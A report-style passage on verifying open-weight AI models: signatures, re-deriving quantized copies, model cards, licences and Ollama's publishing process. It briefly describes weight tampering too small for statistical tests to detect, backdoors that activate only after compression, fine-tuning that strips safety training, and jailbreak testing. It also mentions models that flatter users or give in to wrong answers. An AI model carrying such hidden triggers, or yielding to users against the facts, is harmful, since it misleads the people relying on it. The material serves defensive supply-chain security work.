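Pinning by hash works just as well for models, and so do signatures that identify the publisher. Pinning is arguably easier with weights, because they don't need frequent security updates. But a pinned GGUF file keeps its old chat template, so the integrator still has to watch for corrections to it.

The other defences depend on being able to understand and reproduce the file. SafeDep could read one line of LiteLLM's configuration and explain what it did. Comparing two sets of weights can show that some numbers differ, but not how the model's answers will change. Only the parts written as text or code, such as the chat template, can be read the same way.

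Rebuilding a model is harder still. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the public code it had built them from, and all matched. The equivalent check for a model would be to train it again on the same data. Developers of open-weight models seldom publish all their training data, and few integrators could afford the computing power. Even with both, small differences in the calculations would probably produce slightly different weights. Repeating a model's compression takes much less computing power than repeating its training.

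Flaws in code are also easier to fix than flaws in a model. In 2026 a researcher reported that attackers could insert database commands into LiteLLM's server through the part that checks access keys. LiteLLM announced that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had the flaw and that 1.83.7 fixed it. A model's developer can retrain it to correct unwanted behavior, but retraining may change other answers too, so an integrator would have to test the new version. Integrators can sometimes work around a fault without changing the weights, by adding a filter or using different instructions.

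The database flaw has a public identifier, CVE-2026-42208, and so does the March malware, PYSEC-2026-2. Schaumann (2026) sent the malware's identifier to a security mailing list the next day, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. Automated tools can check an app's lock file against such identifiers and warn its developer. This could also work for model files that contain malware, and Protect AI's database of unsafe models is a step towards it. It suits a model's behaviour less well, because a version of LiteLLM either has the database flaw or doesn't, whereas a model may flatter its users only in some conversations. A compressed copy may do so more or less often than the original, and compressed copies have no shared version numbers that a warning could list.

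Outsiders noticed both LiteLLM attacks within hours. The March malware crashed a computer, and both versions sent data to web addresses that did not belong to LiteLLM. A model can mislead people without crashing a computer or sending data to an outside address.

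## Signed weights and compressed copies: what attestation proves

Developers can sign AI models in much the same way as code packages. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for these signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer helped develop it. A signature exposes any later change to the model's files. But apps on phones and laptops mostly run compressed copies, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover.

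### What a model signature covers

A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the OMS format covers all these files with one signature. The signing tool computes a hash for every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.

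*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry-backed Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature for all of a model's files. If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could pair the current weights with an outdated configuration file, and both signatures would still be valid.

To verify a model, the user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on the disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The user must also tell the tool whose signature to expect, because a tool that accepted any valid signature would accept an attacker's too. The tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), explains that verification has no sensible default settings.

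The check takes little time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds. They want companies to check a model every time it is loaded, because an insider could tamper with it on disk. Their system does the hashing on graphics processors, up to 269 times as fast. The developer of a small app could have it check the model once after each download and accept the risk of later tampering.

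### Who signs models today

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each version just before publication, and the catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, which shows only that a signature exists. To check that their own files match the signature, users download the model and its signature, fetch Nvidia's public certificate and run the free verification tool.

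Some of Nvidia's software also automatically compares downloads with stored checksums, which Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* treats as separate from checking the signature. A checksum catches a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the model may also be able to replace the checksum. The attacker can't produce Nvidia's signature without Nvidia's private key.

Nvidia's instructions use Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, as the worked example. A successful check shows that Nvidia published those files, but not that they match what Meta released. If a model is signed only just before publication, an insider could alter it after training and before it is signed. CoSAI therefore recommends signing at the end of training too.

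IBM signs its Granite models, including the copies on Hugging Face. For versions up to 4.2, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check that the signer was Granite.Preview@ibm.com. From version 5.0, users compare three certificate fingerprints with those on IBM's page. They need this step to tie the signature to IBM, because the certificates trace back to DigiCert, which issues certificates to many companies. IBM still calls model signing experimental.

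To make signing effortless, Google and the model hub Kaggle have built a prototype in which the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) is too optimistic in claiming that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor. If Hugging Face had worked this way in May 2026, the fake Privacy Filter would have carried a valid signature from the Open-OSS account, and that signature would have helped only people who knew to expect one from OpenAI.

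### Why signing the copy isn't enough

CoSAI argues that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true of a site that passes on files unchanged, if users check them, but not of someone who compresses the model, because users expect a compressed file to differ from the original.

CoSAI says that whoever compresses a model should sign the result, but that signature proves only who made the copy. If Alibaba's Qwen team signs a model's weights and a volunteer signs a 4-bit copy, both signatures are valid and neither proves that the copy was made from the original.

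To establish that link, someone has to compress the original weights again and check whether the result is the same file, a process called re-derivation. Software developers have long done something similar by rebuilding programs from their source code. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, are identical when the project builds them twice under deliberately different conditions.

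Liu and Tsai measured how often outsiders could do this for compressed models. They define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the number of files that an outsider can re-derive bit for bit, divided by the number of files examined. An outsider needs five things:

- the original weights;
- the recipe, which sets the precision for each part of the model;
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text;
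- the parts other than weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template;
- the environment, meaning the version of the compression program, the settings used to compile it and the type of processor.

### None of 198 popular repositories had a complete record

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai selected the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai read the metadata of one file from each repository, then checked whether the publisher had made the source weights and any calibration file available and had recorded the program version and environment.

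None of the 198 repositories passed, but that overstates the problem. GGUF has no standard field for the environment, so no publisher could have passed on metadata alone. For 148 of the repositories, a record of the environment was the only thing missing. That figure is generous, because a fine-tuned model's source counted as available if the parent model's weights were public. When the researchers required the repository itself to include full-precision weights, 111 had the necessary files.

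Few publishers put the missing details on their model cards. Nineteen cards named the exact release of llama.cpp, a widely used program for compressing and running GGUF models. Eighteen of those cards came from two publishers' standard templates. No card gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter.

### Two missing settings reproduced seven of eight files

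Liu and Tsai then tried to re-derive some of the files anyway, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file for each of four Qwen models. They chose models compressed by a publisher called bartowski because bartowski discloses more than most. Using only the release named on the card, the published weights and calibration file, and the program's standard recipe, they reproduced one of the eight files.

The first missing setting was the exact recipe. The label "Q4_K_M" on a 4-bit file refers to a standard recipe, but bartowski had kept some parts of the newer models at higher precision. The card omits this, but the file's header lists the precision of every part, so the researchers could recover the recipe from there.

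The other was a difference in rounding. When a program multiplies two numbers and adds a third, some processors do both in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. The results can differ very slightly. That can change which of two almost equal scales the compression program chooses for a block of weights, and the program then stores different numbers.

| Information used | Files reproduced on Intel-type processors | Files reproduced on ARM processors |
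|---|---|---|
| Model card and published files | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the exact recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus separate rounding | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

On Intel-type processors, the newer version of the program already rounded separately, so changing the setting made no difference. Liu and Tsai never matched one file, the 4-bit copy of the oldest model. Bartowski had made it with an earlier release of the program, which adapts to the processor of the computer that compiles it. They tried six configurations, but none reproduced the file.

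They also tried to recreate one calibration file from the sample text linked on the model card. None of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The differences were tiny, but using the new file changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 tensors (blocks of parameters). A publisher therefore has to share the calibration file itself, not just the sample text.

The trial shows that re-derivation is practical for some recent files, but it covers only one compression program and mostly one publisher and model family. An IBM Granite model from the same publisher also matched once the researchers supplied the recipe. Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 files by guessing the missing settings, but nobody knows how many a determined outsider could reproduce this way.

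### Why a near match is not good enough

Untampered copies made on different computers differ slightly, so an outsider who accepts an almost identical copy could miss tampering that falls within those differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could make about two million small, randomly placed changes to a 1.5-billion-parameter model without exceeding the normal variation.

Random changes would probably do little, but a few well-chosen ones can change an answer. The researchers slightly altered the numbers that represent a single word, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The changes were too small for any of their three statistical tests to detect. The method worked on only two of the three prompts they tried, but that is enough to show that similarity doesn't prove that a copy is faithful.

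Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If *m* of a file's *N* blocks have been altered, a verifier who re-derives *k* random blocks finds at least one altered block with probability at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, re-deriving about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is altered, the verifier would have to re-derive 95% of the file for the same chance. The verifier would also have to download all the original weights to confirm that they were genuine, so it is simpler to repeat the whole compression.

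### The proposed manifest

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of all five inputs, including hashes of the source weights and the exact calibration file. Independent rebuilders would use the manifest to repeat the compression and publish signed results in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. An app developer would only have to check the log to see whether the rebuilders got the same file.

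Somebody would have to run the rebuilders, but one honest rebuilder could serve every app that uses a popular copy. A tool called ggufpacker already records the inputs and publishes similar results for the copies it makes. The arithmetic problem can also be fixed easily by compiling llama.cpp to round separately, which made the files identical on two types of computer for all four compression formats that Liu and Tsai tested. The effect on quality was too small to distinguish from zero. A developer proposed making this the default in July 2026, but the proposal was still open in September.

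Even an exact match shows only that the publisher compressed the source weights as claimed. If those weights are malicious, re-derivation reproduces the malicious model. Earlier research has shown that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once compressed. Liu and Tsai couldn't get that attack to work in a preliminary run on a small model, but their method would not catch it. The manifest also would not show whether the publisher had chosen harmless calibration data.

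### Templates and configuration files

Someone can change a model's behaviour by editing the chat template or a configuration file, without changing the weights. A signature that covers only the weights would not reveal the edit.

The quantized-copy trial has the same limitation. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights and took the template and other metadata from the published file, so a match does not show whether the publisher had altered the template. Their proposed manifest includes the template and other metadata for that reason.

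A signature on a whole GGUF file covers the template inside it, but the app may use a different one, as Ollama did in the Gemma 4 case. The signature therefore has to cover everything the app loads, and the app should reject any part that isn't listed in the manifest. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could also reject unlisted additions.

Signing a template doesn't make it correct. Google could sign a Gemma template with a mistake in it, and would then have to sign the corrected version. An integrator can at least compare a copy's template line by line with the one the original developer publishes.

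### Bills of materials for models

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. Software companies use these lists to find which of their programs contain a faulty package. A bill of materials for AI adds parts that ordinary software doesn't have. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* groups its contents into models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance.

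Much of this information already appears in model cards, but a program can't easily extract it. "Every model provider writes it differently," said Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind IBM's Granite models. A shared format would let an integrator search the models it uses for any that descend from a faulty one.

Two software formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI. CycloneDX 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025, and its scope includes machine learning models, according to Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). A model's entry can contain its training settings, datasets and test results. The format can also record who supplied each piece of information, which matters when a redistributor copies the original developer's description into a listing for an altered model.

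Governments have begun to specify what a software bill of materials for AI should include. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first minimum elements for AI, which add to the general ones for software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the guidance groups these elements into seven clusters. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

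These lists don't yet help much with compressed copies. Liu and Tsai examined several specifications, including CycloneDX's format for machine learning, and found that none required the calibration file or enough detail about the environment to repeat a compression. IBM published machine-readable information about Granite 4.0, but describes that information as a first step towards a full bill of materials.

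### Signed claims and tested claims

A developer can sign a model and also sign statements about how it made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes two sets of signed claims. Training claims would cover the data, code, software, hardware and main settings behind a model. Release claims would cover its file format, any code that comes with it, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as internet access. Each claim would include the hash of the model it describes, so that nobody could attach it to a different file.

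An organization would then set up a gate that every model must pass before use. The gate checks the claims, scans the files, and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If a team downloads a model with no known signer, in a format that can run hidden code, the gate quarantines it and records what is missing. The team could then ask for a signature or convert the model to a safer format.

Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. They describe how they plan to measure its coverage, delays and false alarms, and they acknowledge that file checks can't reliably find subtle hidden behaviour. A small team could copy the simplest parts, such as rejecting unsafe formats and denying a model internet access it doesn't need. The training claims depend on developers being willing to publish them.

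A developer's signature on a claim shows only that the developer made it, and the developer could be mistaken or lying. CoSAI overstates this in its example of a developer who signs a statement that a model's score on a test is above some threshold. It says users can then "be assured" of the score. Its remedy for false claims is for users to stop trusting the developers who made them, which works only if somebody tests the claims.

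Some claims are much easier to test than others:

| Signed claim | Who could test it | How |
|---|---|---|
| These are the files we approved | Any user | Hash the files and compare them with the manifest |
| This copy comes from those weights | Anyone with the weights and all the settings | Repeat the compression |
| We trained the model on this data | Very few people outside the company | Repeat the training or inspect the company's records |
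| The model got this score | Anyone who can run the model and obtain the test | Run the test again |

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's test scores by running exactly the model the developer tested. But those scores don't cover a compressed copy, which has a different hash and may answer differently. Whoever compresses the model would have to run the test again and sign a new result. Few small publishers are likely to do this for every copy, especially if they offer the same model at many levels of precision.

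CoSAI also writes that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence if a model fails. This seems wrong, because a signature that ties a faulty model to its developer would, if anything, help the person making the claim.

### What an integrator can check today

An integrator can use free software to verify the files of a signed model from Nvidia or IBM. The integrator should get the expected identity or certificate from the company's own website, because a page that hosts a fake model can also supply a fake identity. OpenSSF recommends checking the files when a developer selects a model for an app and again whenever someone builds another model from it.

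An integrator can usually confirm only which account published a compressed copy and that the file hasn't changed since. The integrator has to trust fewer people if it chooses a copy made by the original developer, such as Google's own 4-bit files for Gemma 4.

The integrator can also download the original weights and compress them itself. llama.cpp does this on an ordinary processor, and Liu and Tsai used one Apple computer and one workstation for their experiments on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The integrator would then know which weights and template went into its copy, and it could record its settings and sign the result. It would no longer depend on an unknown redistributor, but it would need some computing time and disk space. It would also become responsible for testing whether compression had damaged the model.

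Official files need testing too. Liu and Tsai cite a separate study that tested 327 GGUF files and found defective official builds with no obvious sign of their defects. CoSAI's work on signing doesn't cover misinformation or invented answers, and an exact re-derivation would reproduce any dishonesty in the original model.

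## Five hundred model cards: what developers tell those who reuse their models

An integrator who has confirmed where a model file came from still needs to know how the model behaves. Few can test everything themselves, so most start with the model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues at Google introduced in 2019 to describe a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Hugging Face later adopted the format, but uploaders can leave out the sections on risks and limitations.

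In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They checked for a card, a licence and an acceptable use policy, in which the developer lists what people may not do with the model. They also searched the cards for words related to safety.

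| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Three-quarters of the cards include safety information, but much of it is of little use. Chae and colleagues found that developers often rely on general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests or failures. That warning is true of every language model, so it can't help an integrator choose between models.

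### The trouble with counting words

The list of safety words has twelve categories, taken from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The most common was information security, with matches for 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with 256.

Half of the most popular models are counted as discussing weapons of mass destruction, probably because the word "capabilities" counts as a match for that category and for cyberattacks, though for no others. A model card that praises "coding capabilities" is therefore counted as addressing both risks. Similarly, "environment" counts towards environmental impact even when the card is explaining how to set up Python.

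The list also omits "refuse" and "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), so a developer could report detailed refusal tests and still score poorly. The counts roughly measure how much developers write about risk, but not whether an integrator could use that information.

A stricter count gives a much lower figure. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) looked for specific pieces of information about some 98,000 models on Hugging Face. It found a licence for 73.1%, training datasets for 39.4%, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%.

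Those figures are probably too low. The same study found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of the 100 cards it examined listed uses the developer advised against. The larger study's software probably missed information that developers wrote in ordinary prose. Still, *AI Transparency Atlas* found that developers usually documented technical details well but often left out safety information.

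### Popular models are not better documented

Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety words in its documentation, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation. An integrator who assumes that a model with millions of downloads has a thorough card may therefore be wrong.

The developer's identity mattered more. Meta and Google used many safety words, while Alibaba's Qwen team, which made 96 of the 500 models, used few. When the researchers converted each card's text into numbers representing its meaning, cards from the same developer tended to cluster together. Developers seem to write cards according to their own habits, regardless of what their users need.

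This finding covers only the 500 most popular models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier study that rated cards from 0 to 5 and found better cards among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the bottom 1,000. The gap is even larger for datasets. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites research that found documentation for 86% of the 100 most popular datasets but 7.9% of those with no downloads. An integrator can therefore expect a popular model to have a card, but the model's popularity is weak evidence that the card is good.

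### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. It asks mainly for three kinds of information.

The first is the model's heritage, meaning the other models that shaped it. Developers already tend to name the base model they fine-tuned. But they may also train a model on text another model wrote, train it to imitate another model's answers, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up the other's biases and refusal patterns without sharing any of its weights. The card would list these models, how the developer used them and, where possible, what share of the training data came from them.

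The card would also describe how the developer trained the model's behaviour. For each stage, it would state whether the feedback came from people or from an AI model and, if from an AI model, how much of it people had checked. An AI grader may pass any blind spots on to the model it grades.

The rest of the card is mostly about test results and the conditions under which they hold. The developer would report how the model responds to five kinds of misuse:

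- a direct request for something harmful
- the same request in indirect wording
- a request presented as role-play or fiction
- a conversation that becomes more harmful step by step
- a jailbreak attempt

The developer would also give the number of test questions, the date, and whether people or an AI model judged the answers. An integrator needs these details because a model that refuses 95% of direct requests might refuse far fewer of them in a role-play. The card has space for known failures and for anything the developer didn't test, such as other languages.

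These results would apply only to the exact release the developer tested. Anyone who altered the model would have to run new tests and update or replace the card. They could link to the original card but not copy it. This rule is sensible because safety training is easy to damage. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing can remove it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that even fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

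The proposal has some gaps for integrators who use compressed copies. The template has no field for the model's precision, its chat template or the hashes of its files. It also makes numerical test scores optional, and truthfulness appears mainly as a checkbox in that optional part, so a developer could fill in every recommended section and reveal almost nothing about how often the model invents answers. All of these fields would be easy to add.

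### Why a use policy may not bind anyone

A licence gives people permission to use a model, while a use policy lists what they must not do with it. Some developers put the policy inside the licence. Meta does this with Llama 4, so anyone who breaks the policy can lose the right to use the model. Of the 500 models, 89 had a custom licence with a built-in policy, and another 17, all from Google's Gemma family, had a separate policy.

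Far more of the models, 61.4%, had permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Developers sometimes publish a use policy alongside such a licence. Alibaba has one for Qwen on its website, but it releases most of its popular Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy in their cards.

Chae and colleagues argue that in such cases the licence often overrides the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad permission and sets out all the conditions for redistribution, none of which restricts what people may use the work for. A developer who has given that permission can't easily withdraw part of it on another web page.

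The policy might still bind people as a separate contract, but a contract normally requires agreement. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), though rulings vary between jurisdictions. An integrator whose code downloads the model automatically may never have seen the policy or agreed to it.

Even restrictions inside a licence may be hard to enforce. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which generally requires a human author, and courts haven't settled whether it covers a model's weights. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. According to Tse and colleagues, use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

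As a remedy, Chae and colleagues drafted a version of Apache 2.0 for AI models that attaches the use policy to the licence and replaces the usual copyright notice with a model card. Redistributors of Apache software must keep its notices, so redistributors of a model under the new licence would presumably have to pass on its card. The card might help integrators more than the policy would. However, the model would no longer count as open source by the best-known definition, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, doesn't allow licences to restrict fields of use.

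An enforceable policy changes little for an app's users, because it doesn't affect how the model answers. But integrators should still read it. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, restricts some medical and legal uses, which the developer of a health app would need to know.

### RAND's review of 37 model families

A model card can report only tests that someone has run. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly test open-weight models with methods designed for closed ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches that account for the particular risks of open weights, and review how developers tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria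 numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

A developer who tests only the released version of an open-weight model learns little about what it could do after someone modifies it. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to try such modifications before release. Developers could fine-tune the model, edit or remove some of its parameters, or steer its internal activity while it runs. Some of these modifications take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

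Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from harmful fine-tuning before release. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be more dangerous in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls such tests uncommon, and says researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a modified model's worst behaviour.

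These worst-case tests help a developer decide whether to release a model. They matter less to the integrator of a homework app, whose users will run one fixed file and are unlikely to retrain it. The integrator needs ordinary tests of the copy it plans to use.

Tse and colleagues come closer to meeting this need. They want developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, structure or ability to use tools. That list omits compression, though they say elsewhere that it could weaken safeguards. Their framework was developed jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI's involvement makes it more notable that the framework asks so much of developers, but it also gives the company an interest in what counts as good practice.

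### Which information supports which decision

A safety card with dozens of fields would be a lot of work for a volunteer who compresses models. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that long disclosure forms can crowd out the useful parts. A shorter list could start from the decisions an integrator has to make.

| Information | Decision it supports | Effort to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and exact version | Whether published tests and known faults are relevant | One line |
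| Changes made since, including compression and template edits | Which earlier test results to doubt | A few lines |
| Safety tests before and after each change | Whether the model suits this app | Hours to weeks |
| Known failures | What to filter, block or warn users about | Low, once someone has found them |
| Contact for reports | Where to send a fault | One line |
| Withdrawal notices | When to replace the model | Low, but someone has to keep watch |

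The base model and the list of changes should come first. They take almost no effort to provide, and without them an integrator can't tell whether anyone else's findings apply to its copy. A redistributor has little excuse for leaving them out, and an integrator can reasonably reject any model that lacks them.

Tests of the exact copy are the most useful for choosing a model, but also the most expensive. Results from both before and after fine-tuning matter because a single score doesn't show where a problem came from. If a model refused dangerous requests before fine-tuning but not afterwards, the integrator can go back to the earlier version, but if it never refused them, they need a different base model.

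Known failures are nearly as useful to report as test results, and sharing them costs much less. A small publisher that can't afford a full set of tests can still pass on the failures users have reported.

Contacts and withdrawal notices matter after the app is released, because integrators can't adopt a fix they haven't heard about. The template by Chae and colleagues includes a safety contact and a date for the next review, but no withdrawal notice. A notice on the card would also be as easy to miss as the hub's malware warnings. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could automatically pass heritage information from a model to its derivatives. Hubs could pass on withdrawal notices the same way, and a developer's tools could check for them before each new version of the app.

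### A card that lets an integrator say no

Suppose a developer building a homework helper for children aged 10 to 13 finds a compressed model called Tutor-4B. The model and the figures on its card are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Example-4B, version 1.2 |
| Changes | Fine-tuned on 40,000 role-play conversations that another model wrote; compressed to 4 bits |
| Refusal of requests for self-harm methods | 97 of 100 before fine-tuning; 71 of 100 after; not tested after compression |
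| Test conditions | English; one question at a time; no standing instruction |
| Known failures | Often accepts a wrong answer if the user insists |
| Contact | None |

The drop from 97 to 71 is too large to be luck. With 100 questions in each test, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points. If the publisher had used only ten questions, a drop from ten refusals to seven could easily have been chance, so the developer needs to know how many questions the test had.

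The result is more worrying because children will talk to the app over many turns, but the publisher tested only single questions, and nobody has tested the compressed copy that the app would use.

The known failure would be reason enough to reject the model, because if a child insists that seven times eight is 54, a tutor that gives in teaches the child a mistake.

The developer can rule out Tutor-4B in a few minutes without downloading it. They could consider Example-4B instead, since it refused 97 of 100 requests before the fine-tuning, but they would still have to check whether it also gives in to wrong answers. After reading the same card, someone building a fiction-writing app for adults might decide to test Tutor-4B further. If the publisher had written only that the model may produce harmful or inaccurate content, the card would not have helped either developer decide.

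### Can developers report on themselves?

Developers write their own model cards and want their models to look good, so they can leave out bad results or choose tests that the model passes easily. Some may publish impressive safety scores that have little to do with safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

Chae and colleagues accept the problem but say it affects all self-reported information. They argue that selective reporting becomes harder if the card, use policy and licence have to agree. This is not very convincing, since the same developer can write three misleading documents that agree.

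Their other suggestions, which are stronger, are outside audits, checks by model hubs and tests run by the community. In one example of outside review, METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's plans for the harmful fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine and told METR why it had rejected the others. After reading the published results, METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent points. OpenAI still ran the tests and decided which advice to take, but readers of its model card don't have to rely on the company's word alone.

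Few small publishers could arrange such a review, but they can report specific results and share the test questions so that others can check them. Nobody can disprove a warning as general as "may generate harmful content". Self-reported cards are also more believable when they contain bad news, because a publisher has little reason to invent a failure.

Another objection is that people ignore disclosures. Research on privacy notices and nutrition labels has found that they often fail to inform the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, who are better able to use them. Many integrators have those skills, but Nguyen and colleagues' study of flagged models showed that skill doesn't guarantee attention. Putting a card's most important fields at the top, in a format that software can read, could at least help an integrator's tools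 catch what the integrator overlooks.

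## Ollama, Firefox and Nextcloud: apps that choose models for their users

Most people run the model an app offers without opening its model card, so how the developer chose that model matters a lot. Ollama offers a large catalogue of models and lets the user pick. The web browser Firefox runs only models from sources that its maker, Mozilla, has approved. Nextcloud, which organizations install on their own servers for files, email and calls, gives each AI feature a colour grade and lets the organization decide.

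### Anyone can publish on Ollama

A model listed on Ollama can reach many people. Ollama's chief executive, Morgan (2026), writes in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* that about 10 million developers use Ollama every month and that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have it on desktop computers. These are the company's own figures.

According to Ollama's *Importing a Model*, anyone can publish a model by creating an account, adding a key that identifies their computer, putting their username at the front of the model's name and running one upload command. Other people can then install it with one command. The instructions don't describe any review, malware scan or waiting period.

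Official models on Ollama have shorter names than ordinary uploads. A full name consists of a host, a namespace, the model and a version tag. If the user types only the model's name, Ollama fills in its own registry, the namespace "library" and the tag "latest". Official models are in "library", according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. So "dolphin-mistral" is an official model, while "someuser/dolphin-mistral" would be a stranger's upload. Impersonation is harder because ordinary uploads always carry a username, but someone who copies a command from a forum has to know that the name before the slash shows who uploaded the model.

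Neither the instructions nor Ollama's terms of service set a safety test that a model must pass to become official. Official models can also be experimental. In September, Ollama (2026) announced three official models that answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about a text. Bespoke Labs made one, and Together AI made the other two, which Ollama describes as experimental. The announcement included test results, but these measured the models' accuracy on 3,880 decisions across 13 public datasets, which Bespoke Labs chose.

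Ollama checks that each download's hash matches the expected one. Basu's *Ollama Downloader in Rust (ODIR)* quotes the error message shown when the hashes don't match, which often happens on company networks that intercept internet traffic. The check can't catch a model that was already malicious when uploaded. One such model carried a trojan, and a copy stayed on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the original.

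Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid users to transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content", but give less detail than Hugging Face's content policy. They allow Ollama to suspend accounts and make the user solely responsible for checking what a model writes. They also limit Ollama's liability to the amount the user has paid it, or to $100 if the user has never owed it anything.

### What a user sees before installing

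On its official page for dolphin-mistral, Ollama describes the model in one sentence as "the uncensored Dolphin model based on Mistral that excels at coding tasks". The page also shows 1.3 million downloads, the model's size and the install command. Further down, Ollama names the creator, Eric Hartford, and lists the versions.

A developer can learn more from the page for a particular build. Ollama's page for *dolphin-mistral:7b-v2.6-dpo-laser-q4_K_M* gives the file's size, the start of its hash, its precision and its licence. It also shows the chat template and the system prompt, which tells the model that it is a helpful assistant called Dolphin. A developer could use the page to spot an altered template before installing anything. The page has no test results, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses dangerous requests or invents answers.

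The only warning in Ollama's list is the word "uncensored", which appears in the short descriptions of only four of the eight official Dolphin models. The most popular, dolphin3, had 3.5 million of the family's roughly 6.6 million downloads in that listing, and its description calls it "the ultimate general purpose local model". The text accompanying another Dolphin 3.0 model on Ollama is much more explicit: "Dolphin does not impose its ethics or guidelines on you." A developer who chose dolphin3 from the list alone could easily miss this.

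Short names also make it harder for integrators to know which version of a model their users will get. Hartford released six versions of dolphin-mistral between October 2023 and March 2024, and at least two of them corrected mistakes in training. An app that requests only "dolphin-mistral" could therefore give two users different models, and the developer may have tested neither.

### 1,643 apps built on stripped models

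The September 2026 study by 10a Labs, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, shows what developers have built with models like Dolphin. The researchers searched GitHub using 59 terms for model names, 37 terms for kinds of application and 21 topic tags. They also checked the accounts of known developers and searched in Chinese and Japanese. They classified the resulting 44,705 candidate repositories and removed everything that wasn't an application, which left 1,643. The study gives no separate counts for applications that integrate a stripped model, recommend one or make one the default.

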